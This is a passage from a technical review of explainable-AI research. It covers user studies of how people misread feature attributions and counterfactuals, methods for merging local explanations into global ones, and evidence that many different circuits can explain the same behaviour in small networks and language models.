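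Technical training does not remove the difficulty. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) studied 46 people with experience in machine learning or data science. Each saw either LIME or SHAP explanations of a model that classified Boston homes as low, medium or high in price. The researchers hid the names of the model's five features because people in a trial run had relied on their own ideas about things like crime rates instead of reading the explanations.

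Participants studied three explained predictions, one for each price class, and then said what the model would predict for two new homes. The model misclassified both homes, so knowing about house prices was not enough. Across both groups, 35 of the 92 answers were right, little better than guessing among three classes. Participants then saw explanations of other misclassified homes and of counterfactual examples, all close to the boundary between two classes. When they repeated the test with the same two homes, 54 of the 92 answers were right. This suggests that a few well-chosen cases can teach people more than typical ones, though some of the improvement may have come from practice.

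About three-quarters of the participants said, realistically, that the original three explanations were not enough to judge a new home. They were less realistic about an earlier task. Of 20 people asked, 15 found the first of two homes harder than the second, yet none of those 15 answered the questions about the second home correctly.

A developer could give people a general account of a model instead of leaving them to build one from single cases. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) showed 50 people predictions of heart disease from small decision trees. Some explanations gave only the rule that applied to the patient, and others listed every rule that led to a prediction of high risk. Most participants preferred the full list. When the trees were larger, people made more errors about which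 features mattered, but they did not find the explanations significantly less complete or harder to understand. So a complete and faithful account can give people the same false confidence as a set of partial ones.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

People can also misunderstand an explanation before they try to combine it with others, by inferring something it doesn't contain. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The explanations described models that predict a person's risk of chronic disease. These models were simple enough to describe exactly, so every explanation was faithful and any misunderstanding came from how people read it.

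Participants saw four types of explanation: a ranking of features by their overall importance, a chart of how the prediction changes with two features, a counterfactual, and the model's own equation or tree. For each one, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to decide only one of the statements. For example, a chart of body mass index and glucose, with the other five features held fixed, can't show that these two are the most influential of the seven.

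Participants correctly judged statements about information in the explanation in 85 per cent of cases for the two-feature chart and 68 per cent for the importance ranking, compared with 53 per cent for counterfactuals and 50 per cent for the model itself. They were much worse at recognising statements that could not be inferred from the explanation. Their best result was 39 per cent, for counterfactuals, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three answers. "Cannot infer" was correct for four of the eight statements, but participants chose it for fewer than two on average.

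Participants who understood the information in an explanation well were no better at recognising when it didn't support a statement. For the importance ranking and the model itself, participants who accepted or rejected an unsupported statement were more confident than those who realised that they couldn't tell whether it was true.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations which are easier to understand are more likely to mislead. Their results only partly support this. The model's equation or tree was the hardest to understand, yet people read too much into it about as often as they did with the charts. Counterfactuals did best, but they also drew the most complaints about lacking detail. People who are dissatisfied with an explanation may simply be more willing to say that it doesn't answer the question.

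### Choosing explanations that correct each other

Each explanation in that study concerned a different disease, so participants could not check one against another. A provider could add a second explanation to supply information that people would otherwise infer wrongly from the first. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) call such pairs complementary explanations in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*. They argue that a list of warnings could not replace the second explanation, because an explanation leaves out far too much to list and the reader would still lack the missing information.

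A good partner, in their proposal, adds something new, may describe the model at a different level of detail, repeats little, and shares enough context for the reader to connect the two. They express part of this as a formula:

*IG*(*Y*, *X*) = *H*(*Y*) − *I*(*X*; *Y*)

*H*(*Y*) is the amount of understandable information in the second explanation, *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the amount it shares with the first, and *IG* is the amount it adds to the first. The overlap should be small but not zero. Decision rules and a counterfactual overlap too much, because both describe which feature values lead to which outcome. There is too little overlap between a counterfactual, which concerns a single person, and a ranking of features over all cases, which concerns the whole model.

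Their preferred pair is an attribution and a counterfactual for the same person. Suppose an attribution shows that cholesterol contributes most to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack. The patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual might show that the prediction would change with slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise. But a patient who saw only the counterfactual might think that blood pressure and exercise matter most, and the attribution would correct that impression.

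The formula is more of an illustration than a measure. The paper suggests some ways to estimate the amount of information, such as the length of an explanation or the number of features in it, but doesn't calculate a value for any pair or report any test with users. The two explanations in the example name different factors, and a patient might see a contradiction unless they know that one divides up the present risk while the other describes a change.

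### Three explanations on one screen

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, watched people deal with such combinations. They interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no formal training in machine learning. A neural network gave an applicant called Alex a score of 31 for a higher credit limit, and he needed 50. The participants saw Alex's Shapley values, a counterfactual, and a set of response curves, one for each feature, which show how his score would change if that feature varied and everything else stayed the same. (The technical name is individual conditional expectation, or ICE.)

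The nine participants first saw one explanation at a time and answered four questions about it. The table shows which questions each explanation can answer and, for those it can't, how many participants drew an answer from it anyway.

| Question about Alex | Shapley values | Counterfactual | Response curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features had the biggest impact? | yes | no (7 people) | no (9 people) |
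| Did his value for this feature help or hurt? | yes | no (4) | no (6) |
| What if this value increased? | no (4) | no (1) | yes |
| What could he change to reach 50? | no (3) | yes | yes |

People filled the gaps with plausible assumptions. They assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones, and that the feature with the steepest curve had affected the score most. But a curve can be steep even if Alex's value for that feature is ordinary and has hardly moved his score from the average. All nine participants also assumed that Alex's curves would hold for other applicants.

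The researchers call these explanations "leaky", after a term from software engineering. A simplification leaks when people can't use it correctly without knowing the details it hides.

Whether some of the supposed errors really are errors depends on what the question means. One participant said that Alex's number of loans had a positive effect because it was at the peak of its curve. The study counts this as unsupported, since the curve doesn't show the feature's contribution relative to a typical applicant. But with everything else fixed, no other number of loans on the curve would have given Alex a higher score, so in that sense his number did help. An everyday question about what mattered can have more than one true answer, as with the flagged payment in the theory section.

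The participants then saw all three explanations together on a dashboard. The dashboard contained the answer to every question, but most people kept returning to the explanation they found most intuitive. The other explanations sometimes strengthened an early misreading. One participant had ranked the features by the steepness of their curves, found that the Shapley values seemed to match this ranking, and concluded that steepness was a valid way to rank features. The ranking may well have been right for Alex, but the same reasoning could fail for another applicant. Another participant couldn't make sense of the Shapley values and ignored them.

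An AI assistant that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either. One participant read about Shapley values and still thought the features in the counterfactual were the important ones. The assistant had given the right information but hadn't said what was wrong with the participant's earlier reasoning.

Nine interviews can show how these mistakes arise, but not how common they are. The paper also doesn't report how many people the dashboard misled further and how many it corrected.

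### Adding a scope note and then a second explanation

Xuan and colleagues redesigned the assistant and called it the Explanation Navigator. When someone asks a question, a language model checks it against a written description of what the displayed explanation can and cannot show. If the explanation doesn't cover the question, the assistant says so, explains why, and presents another explanation that does. Ordinary software calculates the numbers so that the language model doesn't invent them. The design follows research on refutation texts, which correct a false belief by stating it, explaining why it is wrong, and offering a better one.

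The researchers tested the assistant in an online experiment with 316 people. Half saw Shapley values, which the paper calls local feature importance, and the other half saw response curves. Within each half, one group had only the explanation and a brief note about its purpose. Another group could question a limited assistant that only explained what was out of scope. The last group had the full Explanation Navigator. After practising on two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new ones without an assistant. "Cannot tell from this explanation" was the right answer to six of the ten.

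| Share of correct answers | Explanation only | With scope notes | With scope notes and a second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, all ten questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Shapley values, six out-of-scope questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Response curves, all ten questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| Response curves, six out-of-scope questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Two of the overall figures for Shapley values don't match the paper's separate results. People given only the explanation answered 67.6 per cent of the four in-scope questions and 28.7 per cent of the other six correctly, which works out to 44.3 per cent overall. The same calculation for the full assistant gives 71.6 per cent. These corrections hardly change the size of the improvement.

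The overall scores should also be read with care, because someone who answered "cannot tell" every time would score 60 per cent, more than either group that had only an explanation. But the assistants did make people better at telling in-scope questions from out-of-scope ones, not just more hesitant. Hesitancy alone would have lowered accuracy on the in-scope questions, but accuracy on them rose. For Shapley values, it went from 67.6 per cent to 79.2 with scope notes and 80.4 with the full assistant.

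The comparison with the explanation-only groups probably overstates how much both assistants helped. Only people with an assistant received instructions to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show, along with sample questions about those limits. They also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others. The effect of adding a second explanation is easier to trust, because both groups with an assistant had the same instructions and took about the same time. Adding the second explanation improved out-of-scope accuracy by 16 points for Shapley values and 26 points for response curves.

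This is the best evidence so far that a second explanation can help people understand the first. Xuan and colleagues suggest that it works by contrast, because seeing what an answer to their question looks like makes people realise that the original explanation didn't contain one. The experiment doesn't show that the scope note is necessary, since no group received a second explanation without it. The support for including both comes from the nine interviews and the research into refutation texts.

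Even with the full assistant, people missed more than a third of the out-of-scope questions a few minutes after practising. The test also covered only whether they knew the limits of one explanation. It didn't measure whether they could combine several into an account of the model, or whether they trusted the model or relied on it. The closest result is on satisfaction with the explanation, where scope notes alone made people rate the Shapley values as less detailed. Adding the second explanation removed that effect. A provider that wants satisfied customers therefore has a reason to leave out the notes if it won't offer another explanation too.

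### When explanations seem to conflict

People who notice a conflict between explanations don't necessarily trust the model less. In the interviews, the participant who compared a ranking for Alex with a ranking for all applicants called the difference "very confusing". The one who couldn't reconcile the Shapley values with the response curves used only the curves, much like the data scientists who settled disagreements by picking a favourite method. In each case the person lost confidence in an explanation, or in their own understanding of it, but didn't question the model's score.

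Both of those conflicts were only apparent, because the explanations answered different questions. Jalali and colleagues found similar confusion with a single method. LIME's explanation for one low-priced home was that a feature was below 0.26, and for another that the same feature was between 0.26 and 0.36. Both explanations can be true, since homes in either range may be cheap, but many participants found the changing ranges confusing. One participant also couldn't understand why the same range appeared for homes in two different price classes. After the researchers explained that the effect depended on the other features, the participant accepted this but said it wasn't intuitive.

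The problem with SHAP was that the software stretched the bars to fill each chart, so a feature with a tiny effect in one chart could have a longer bar than a feature with a large effect in another. Participants who compared bars across charts saw differences that weren't in the numbers.

Jalali and colleagues recommend that explanations be consistent and use fixed scales. Fixed scales would remove a false conflict without making the explanations less faithful. Making the ranges match is riskier, because a feature may really have a different effect in two homes, and hiding this would make an explanation less faithful. A better option would be to show the other feature that accounts for the difference, as the researchers did when they spoke to the participant.

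A conflict between explanations should lower someone's trust in a prediction only if such conflicts are more common when the prediction is wrong. Two explanations with different scopes can differ just as much when the model is right, so a user who became suspicious every time would reject good advice along with bad. But when one text argues that an answer is right and another argues that it is wrong, at least one of those conclusions must be false. In the entrance-exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who read arguments for and against an answer accepted fewer wrong answers than people who read only the argument in favour, but they also accepted fewer right ones. The groups were small, so this is only weak evidence that open disagreement makes people more selective, and part of the effect may be general caution.

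## Computational tests of merging many explanations into one

People who read a dozen explanations of a model seldom form an accurate general picture of it, so researchers have written software to combine them. The merged explanation can fail by giving different outputs from the model, which is a loss of fidelity, or by giving the same outputs as the model for reasons that differ from those in the original local explanations.

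### Ten decisions and three rules

Suppose a lender's model has approved five applicants and refused five. Someone condenses the ten local explanations into three rules and applies them in order.

| Rule | Applicants covered | Model's decisions | Rule is right for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse anyone with a past default | 4 | 3 refused, 1 approved | 3 |
| Refuse anyone else with a short credit history | 3 | 2 refused, 1 approved | 2 |
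| Approve everyone else | 3 | 3 approved | 3 |

The rules match the model for 8 of the 10 applicants, so their fidelity is 0.8. They refuse two applicants the model approved, one with a past default but a guarantor, and one with a short history but large savings. The overall figure doesn't show that the rules match the model on all five refusals but only three of the five approvals.

Fidelity depends on how many rules the reader will accept. "Refuse everyone" matches the model's decisions for 5 of the 10 applicants, and "refuse anyone with a past default, approve everyone else" matches 7. Adding an exception for guarantors to the three rules raises this to 9, and adding another for large savings raises it to 10. But each exception rests on a single applicant. The one with the guarantor may also have had a high income, and the model may have approved her for that instead, so the exception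 has to be tested on new applicants.

Agreement with the local explanations can be lower than fidelity. Suppose the model would have refused one of the applicants with a past default anyway because he had borrowed too much, and his local explanation gives that as the reason. The rule about past defaults gives the right decision but a different reason. If the rules match the local explanations of the other seven applicants whose decisions they get right, they get both the decision and the reason right for 7 applicants in 10.

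### Selecting explanations and merging similar ones

The simplest way to summarise many explanations is to show only a few. Ribeiro and colleagues added a procedure to LIME, called the submodular pick, that selects explanations which together mention as many important features as possible. If *W*ᵢⱼ is the size of feature *j*'s weight in explanation *i*, the feature's importance is *I*ⱼ = √(Σᵢ *W*ᵢⱼ). The procedure looks for the set *V*, of at most *B* explanations, with the highest value of

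Σⱼ *I*ⱼ × (1 if any explanation in *V* uses feature *j*, otherwise 0).

Suppose past default has an importance of 3, short history 2 and savings 1. Two explanations that both cite default and history score 5 together. Replacing one of them with an explanation that cites savings raises the score to 6.

Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in which the choice of cases matters. A classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism classified 94 per cent of new messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting". That word appears in 22 per cent of the training messages, so someone who opened five at random would have a 29 per cent chance of not seeing it.

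The pick leaves the selected explanations unchanged and discards the others. It doesn't show which new cases each explanation fits. It can also hide variation, because *W* records the size of a weight but not its direction. Once the set includes an applicant helped by a feature, adding one harmed by the same feature doesn't raise the score.

Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2020), in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, merge explanations instead. Their method builds a tree with one explanation per case at the bottom, explanations of groups in the middle and a single global explanation at the top. In its simplest form, it minimises

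Σᵢ Σ_z ψ(*x*ᵢ, *z*) (*f*(*z*) − θᵢ·*z*)² + Σᵢ αᵢ|θᵢ| + β Σᵢ<ⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖,

where θᵢ is the list of weights that explains case *x*ᵢ, *f* is the model, and ψ gives more importance to altered copies *z* that are close to *x*ᵢ. The first two parts do what LIME does, favouring explanations that are accurate and short, and the third penalises differences between explanations. With β at 0, the result is an ordinary LIME explanation for each case. As β rises, explanations move together and merge.

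In the loan formula from the opening section, high utilisation had a Shapley value of 2 for an applicant with a short credit history and 0 for one with a long history. Suppose these are the two local weights, and that moving a weight by *d* lowers accuracy by *d*². The best weights are then 2 − β/2 and β/2, which both equal 1 when β reaches 2. At that point the group explanation gives both applicants a weight of 1, which was true of neither, and no longer shows that utilisation matters only when the history is short.

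Ramamurthy and colleagues compared their tree method with the submodular pick and with clustering finished LIME explanations. Clustering doesn't recheck the fit against the model. For each new case, they used the explanation of the most similar training case, then measured how much of the variation in a neural network's outputs these explanations reproduced. With only a few groups, the tree did better than both alternatives on four classification datasets. On a fifth dataset, about cars' fuel consumption, it did about as well as clustering.

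They also compared each method's ranking of features with a random forest's own ranking. On home-loan data, the rank correlation was 0.69 for the tree, 0.66 for LIME and 0.65 for clustering. The tree had a higher correlation than LIME on all five datasets, but on one it was far below clustering, at 0.30 compared with 0.53. The forest's own ranking is another summary of the model, so a higher correlation is only indirect evidence of fidelity.

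In one test, 30 data scientists each saw one method's summary of a loan model, which divided applicants into four groups. They then assigned ten new applicants to groups and guessed the model's predicted probability of repayment for each. Those who saw the tree's summary chose the right group 7 times in 10, while the others averaged fewer than 3, close to guessing. The right group was defined as the one whose feature contributions were closest to the applicant's, so this result shows that people could use the groups but not that the groups described the model well. The guesses of the model's predictions are better evidence of how well the groups described it. Their mean squared error was about 0.036 with the tree, which was lower than with the other methods but still means a typical error of 19 percentage points.

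Someone must also choose the weights *w*, which determine which explanations should resemble each other. In the tests on public data, Ramamurthy and colleagues linked cases with neighbouring model outputs, so two applicants with nearly the same score could end up in one group even if the model had lowered their scores for unrelated reasons.

An engineer who reviewed the method's groups for 2,500 oil wells recognised that two groups contained pumps from different manufacturers. This made the engineer trust the model more, but it is evidence only that the groups are plausible.

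### Copying the explanations as well as the outputs

A developer can build a simple model from explanations instead of averaging them. *Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations* (Pedapati, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) starts with two altered versions of each case. One keeps the original model's decision while using as little of the case's information as possible. The other, a counterfactual, changes the decision by altering as few features as possible.

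Their example is an applicant with a debt of 30,000 and a salary of 50,000, whom the model refuses. It would still refuse him with a debt of 20,000 but would approve him with a salary of 70,000. Together these give a condition for refusal:

debt of at least 20,000 AND salary below 70,000.

The method rounds the thresholds and adds outer limits so that the condition doesn't extend to applicants very different from this one. It then checks every training case against every condition and trains a small decision tree on the yes-or-no answers. The tree keeps the combinations of features that appeared in the explanations but loses the exact thresholds and any condition it doesn't use.

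Pedapati and colleagues' test of agreement is strict. If *B* is the original model, *T* the tree, *p* the altered case that keeps the decision and *n* the one that changes it, the tree passes for a case *x* only when

*T*(*x*) = *B*(*x*), *T*(*p*) = *B*(*x*) and *T*(*n*) ≠ *B*(*x*).

The table shows the percentage of cases that pass for this tree and for two ordinary trees, on the four datasets where the software could find both kinds of altered case.

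| Dataset | Tree built from explanations | Tree trained on the model's outputs | Tree trained on the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomical objects | 48.8% | 33.6% | 31.1% |
| Breast tumours | 50.1% | 22.5% | 18.8% |
| Waveforms | 19.6% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| Credit cards | 7.0% | 4.5% | 3.5% |

Building the tree from explanations helped on all four datasets, but the tree still failed the test in about half of the cases or more. On two other datasets, where the test left out the third condition, the tree passed in 57 and 69 per cent of cases and had little or no advantage over the other trees.

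The astronomical data show how much fidelity and agreement can differ. The neural network was right for 99.68 per cent of test cases and the tree for 97.68 per cent. Their decisions can differ only when at least one is wrong, so they must have made the same decision in at least 97.3 per cent of cases. Even so, the tree reproduced the network's decision and both parts of its explanation in fewer than half of the cases. This test is demanding because the altered cases lie close to the boundary between decisions, where a small error in a threshold matters most. But a refused applicant who wants to know what to change needs to know where that boundary lies.

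The conditions can also be too long to read. For the breast tumours, where agreement was highest, the tree's most important condition sets limits on 30 measurements. Someone, such as an auditor, could trace a single decision through such a tree but could hardly keep the whole explanation in mind. As with the coherent reasons for the zoo animals, greater consistency made the explanation much longer.

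### One change for many decisions

Counterfactuals can share a direction of change. Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Perspectives*, give every member of a group the same direction *d* and let each member move a different distance *k* along it, so that *x*′ = *x* + *k*·*d*. Leaving out some technical terms, their method minimises

total distance + λ × (failures to change the decision) + λₚ × (unrealistic results) + λₖ × (spread over many groups).

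The method chooses the groups and the directions at the same time. If every case has its own direction, the result is an ordinary set of local counterfactuals. If all cases share one direction, the result is a global explanation.

A successful group counterfactual is true of each member, since the model would change its decision, but the change is larger than each member needs. Suppose one applicant needs £5,000 more income and another needs £3,000 less debt. The shared advice "earn £5,000 more and owe £3,000 less" might work for both, but each would be making a change they didn't need.

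On a synthetic dataset of two interlocking half-moons, Furman and colleagues' results show the cost. Distances here are on the datasets' own scale.

| Explanation | Decisions changed | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change for each case (Wachter and colleagues' method) | 100% | 0.16 |
| Realistic change for each case | 100% | 0.30 |
| Shared directions, about 11 groups | 100% | 0.46 |
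| One shared direction | 91% | 0.45 |

Requiring realistic results nearly doubled the distance, and sharing directions increased it by another half. A different method changed every decision with one direction and a distance of only 0.30, but its results were less realistic. On home-loan data, one direction changed every decision with an average distance of 0.36, compared with 0.47 for separate realistic changes. The separate changes were longer because they produced slightly more realistic applications. Sharing can't explain the shorter distance, because the separate changes could have been identical to the shared one.

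None of these measures compares the shared direction with each person's own counterfactual. A group could have a perfect success rate even if its shared advice involved different features from the advice its members would have received separately.

Artelt, Vrachimis and colleagues (2022), in *One Explanation to Rule them All*, look for one counterfactual that covers several models with the same input. Their test used a simulated water network with 29 pressure sensors. For each sensor, a simple model predicted the reading from the other sensors, and an alarm sounded if the real reading was too far from the prediction. The method looks for the smallest change to the readings that would have silenced all the alarms:

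minimise distance(*x*′, *x*) + λ Σᵢ ξᵢ, where model *i* may miss its target by at most its tolerance plus ξᵢ.

The terms ξᵢ allow some models to remain unsatisfied, at a price, because a single change that suits all of them may not exist.

The researchers simulated 434 scenarios with one faulty sensor each and took the sensor with the largest proposed change as the suspect. The joint counterfactual identified the faulty sensor in 97 per cent of cases. A majority vote over separate counterfactuals, one for each model, identified it in none. The separate counterfactuals almost always pointed to the same wrong sensor.

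The separate explanations could still have been faithful, since changing that sensor's reading may well have been the easiest way to change each model's prediction. But each explanation was about only one model, and the vote used them as evidence about the cause of all the alarms. Someone who saw the same sensor in nearly every explanation would probably have felt confident that it was the cause.

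### Averaging and shared errors

A simple calculation shows when averaging helps. Suppose *L* methods estimate the same quantity, all share an error *b*, and each also has an independent random error with variance σ². The expected squared error of their average is

*b*² + σ²/*L*.

Averaging more methods reduces the effect of their individual errors but leaves their shared error unchanged. If a feature's true contribution is 2 and three methods estimate it at 2.4, 3.0 and 3.6, the average is 3.0. The individual errors cancel out, but the shared error of 1 remains, so the average is less accurate than the first method's estimate.

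The formula also assumes that the methods estimate the same thing, and often they don't. In the theory section's example of a payment with both suspicious features, removing a feature gave it an importance of 0 and adding it alone gave 1. With the stricter filter, removing it gives 1 and adding it alone gives 0. The average is 0.5 for both filters, so it can't show which one the bank uses.

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues tested averaging in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (in the conference volume *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Guidotti, Schmid and Longo, 2025). They combined Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layerwise relevance propagation, three methods that trace a neural network's output back to its inputs. They point out that a plain average can hide an important feature. If the three methods give a feature scores of *v*, *v* and −2*v*, the average is 0,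 although the feature mattered under every method.

Their alternative averages ranks and ignores the signs, except to move a feature down when the methods disagree about its direction:

score = (Σ *w* × *r* / Σ *w*) × (1 + 0.15*n*).

Here *r* is the feature's rank in one method, *w* is a weight that is larger for smaller attributions, and *n* is the number of methods that disagree about the sign. A lower score means a more important feature. This avoids the cancellation, but the result is only a ranking, so a reader can't tell whether a feature counted for or against the decision.

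Vascotto and colleagues tested robustness, meaning how similar the ranking stays when the input changes slightly. At the same threshold, the rank method produced more robust explanations than the plain average on three of eight datasets and fewer on four. On the remaining dataset, neither produced any. The robustness of a combined explanation fell within the range of its components' robustness. Averaging therefore protects someone who doesn't know which method is best from relying entirely on the worst one, but it didn't improve on the best one.

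Robustness still gave some information about when to be cautious. On home-loan data, three networks of similar accuracy disagreed on 18 per cent of the applicants with robust explanations and 44 per cent of the others. On a dataset of dried beans, there was almost no difference between the two groups.

The study didn't test fidelity, because real data come without a correct explanation to compare with. A stable explanation can be wrong in the same way every time. All three methods give a feature an attribution of 0 whenever its value is 0. Suppose a network receives the number of savings accounts as a plain count and rejects an applicant because she has none. All three methods would give that feature 0, so their average would also be 0, and adding similar methods wouldn't change it.

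Tests with a known rule can expose such errors. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) used such a test to examine averaging explanations over cases instead of methods. They trained a network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones in pictures where the bars were also red or green. The colour was unrelated to the right answer, and the network classified every test picture correctly.

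They then measured how much the network relied on each concept. TCAV, an established method, finds a direction inside the network that corresponds to a concept such as "green". Its score is the share of pictures for which moving in that direction raises the output for a class. By this measure, colour mattered significantly in two of the network's three layers. The score counts only the sign of each effect, so an effect of 0.001 in every picture gets the same score as an effect of 0.5.

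Schrouff and colleagues instead used Integrated Gradients to measure the size of each concept's contribution, then averaged the results. Colour scored close to 0, as it should. Orientation scored about 50 per cent for pictures with vertical bars and −50 per cent for pictures with horizontal ones. Averaging over all the pictures would have cancelled these scores out and made orientation, the only concept that mattered, look irrelevant, so the average has to be taken within each class.

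They also tested whether such summaries help people predict a model. They asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners whether an image classifier would label each of 40 pictures a zebra. Participants were right 69 per cent of the time with no explanation, 65 per cent with only the averaged scores, and 82 per cent with both the averaged scores and the scores for each picture. Many of the pictures were deliberately unusual, such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey, which puts a general summary at a disadvantage. No group saw the individual scores alone, so the averaged scores may have contributed nothing to the improvement.

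## Repeated analysis: how many mechanisms fit a single behaviour

Rules and averages fitted to a model's decisions can match its outputs without showing how the network computes them. Researchers who look inside a network hope to find the steps it actually uses. If they succeed, two teams studying the same behaviour in the same network should find the same steps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) test this expectation in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* using the statistical concept of identifiability. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes a given set of tests.

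### Two routes to a mechanism

A mechanistic explanation has to state what the network computes and where in the network this happens. Méloux and colleagues describe two ways to find one. Researchers can look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts, or they can propose an algorithm and then search the network for neurons that carry out its steps.

Researchers judge a circuit by its circuit error:

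circuit error = 1 − average of [*S*(*x*) = *g*(*x*)],

where the bracket is 1 if the circuit *S* and the full model *g* give the same output for input *x*, and 0 if they don't. A circuit with an error of 0 matches the model on every test input.

A proposed algorithm has to pass a different test. The easiest example to follow is exclusive-or (XOR), the behaviour in Méloux and colleagues' first experiment. XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, and outputs 1 if both checks succeed. Another checks whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds.

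| Inputs (A, B) | At least one | Not both | A without B | B without A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher thinks a neuron holds the result of "at least one". She runs the network on (1,0) and records the neuron's activity. She then runs it on (1,1), replacing the neuron's activity with the recorded value. "At least one" is 1 for both inputs, so the output should stay at 0. If the neuron held "A without B" instead, the swap would change that result from 0 to 1, and the output would become 1. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps, over all pairs of inputs, in which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. With four inputs there are 16 pairs, and a perfect score is 1.

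This test is demanding because it covers the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. No neuron could pass it for both "at least one" and "A without B". But a researcher can look for each algorithm in different neurons, and may find both in the same network.

### Every explanation of one small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network is small enough for a computer to test every circuit in it, and 85 circuits had zero error. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, a simple operation on zeros and ones. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

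For the other route, they tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect mappings, counting only minimal ones. A perfect mapping assigns an algorithm's steps to neurons so that every swap gives the predicted result. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so the test did not determine which algorithm the network uses or where in the network it runs.

A second XOR network of the same size shows how a single circuit can have so many interpretations. One of its neurons was most active when both inputs were 0, less active when one was 1, and least active when both were 1. To interpret the neuron as a logic gate, an analyst must choose a threshold above which its activity counts as 1. The neuron computes "not both" if the threshold is low and "neither" if it is higher. One circuit in this network had 24 interpretations. In half of them, this neuron computed "not both" and its neighbour computed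 "neither", and in the other half the two were reversed.

Some of these interpretations may not really conflict. The two readings of the neuron conflict only because Méloux and colleagues allowed each step just two values. The neuron has three levels of activity, and a description that kept all three would imply both readings. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only by a redundant connection. Even so, the researchers consider most of the explanations incompatible, because they have the same goal and level of detail but describe different computations or place the same computation in different neurons. A pluralist who accepts different explanations for different purposes would still have to choose between these.

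Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit counts are too low because the search skipped circuits that used more than about 70 per cent of the network.

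Nobody can list every circuit in a large network, but researchers can show that many exist. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, searched only its last few layers, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue through each of these, so the full network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209.

### Different circuits in language models

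Language models have a different architecture from these toy networks and learn from far more varied data, so they might learn only one mechanism for each task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative mechanisms in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 often used in circuit research. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary".

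The researchers used software to search for a small set of connections that could do the task with all other connections set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. With either set, the model chose the right name every time. One set had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, and they shared only 96, which is 4.1 per cent of the connections in either set. The researchers also ran the search 20 times from random starting points without the penalty, and only 20 connections appeared in every result.

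A set of connections that can do a task alone may not be what the full model uses. When Chen and colleagues removed the first set from GPT-2 and left the rest running, the model chose the right name only 46 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing. The remaining connections included 1,193 of the 1,289 in the second set, which can do the task when everything else is off. The second set may have failed here because the 96 missing connections are essential, or because other parts of the model interfered. Chen and colleagues believe that both mechanisms are active in normal operation, but this result leaves room for doubt.

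They also looked for a core that every mechanism needs, and found three connections that could do the task alone with 86.7 per cent accuracy. Removing any one of them from the full model made almost no difference, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31 per cent. When the researchers banned all three, they found no good circuit for the full task, but they did find good ones after splitting the task by the order of the names. They conclude that no single connection is indispensable. But once the order is fixed, the right answer is always the name in the same position, so these circuits may have solved an easier problem.

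Circuits with different connections can also compute the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested five Pythia models on a copying task. The model reads five words, then a target word, then ten filler words, then the first five words again, and has to produce the target. The researchers extracted 75 circuits in all, using rare words in some tests and common words in others. The circuits for rare words were larger and had different connections, so comparing diagrams might suggest that the models use a separate mechanism to copy rare words.

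Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence of this. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one group of words also helped with the other groups. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99 per cent of their performance. Swapping internal activity between rare and common words did not disrupt the copying. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests distinguished the two. The tests could still have missed differences in accuracy of one or two percentage points, or differences in the features inside a component.

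The way researchers test a circuit can hide such variation. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A circuit diagram may therefore show far fewer connections than the researchers tested.

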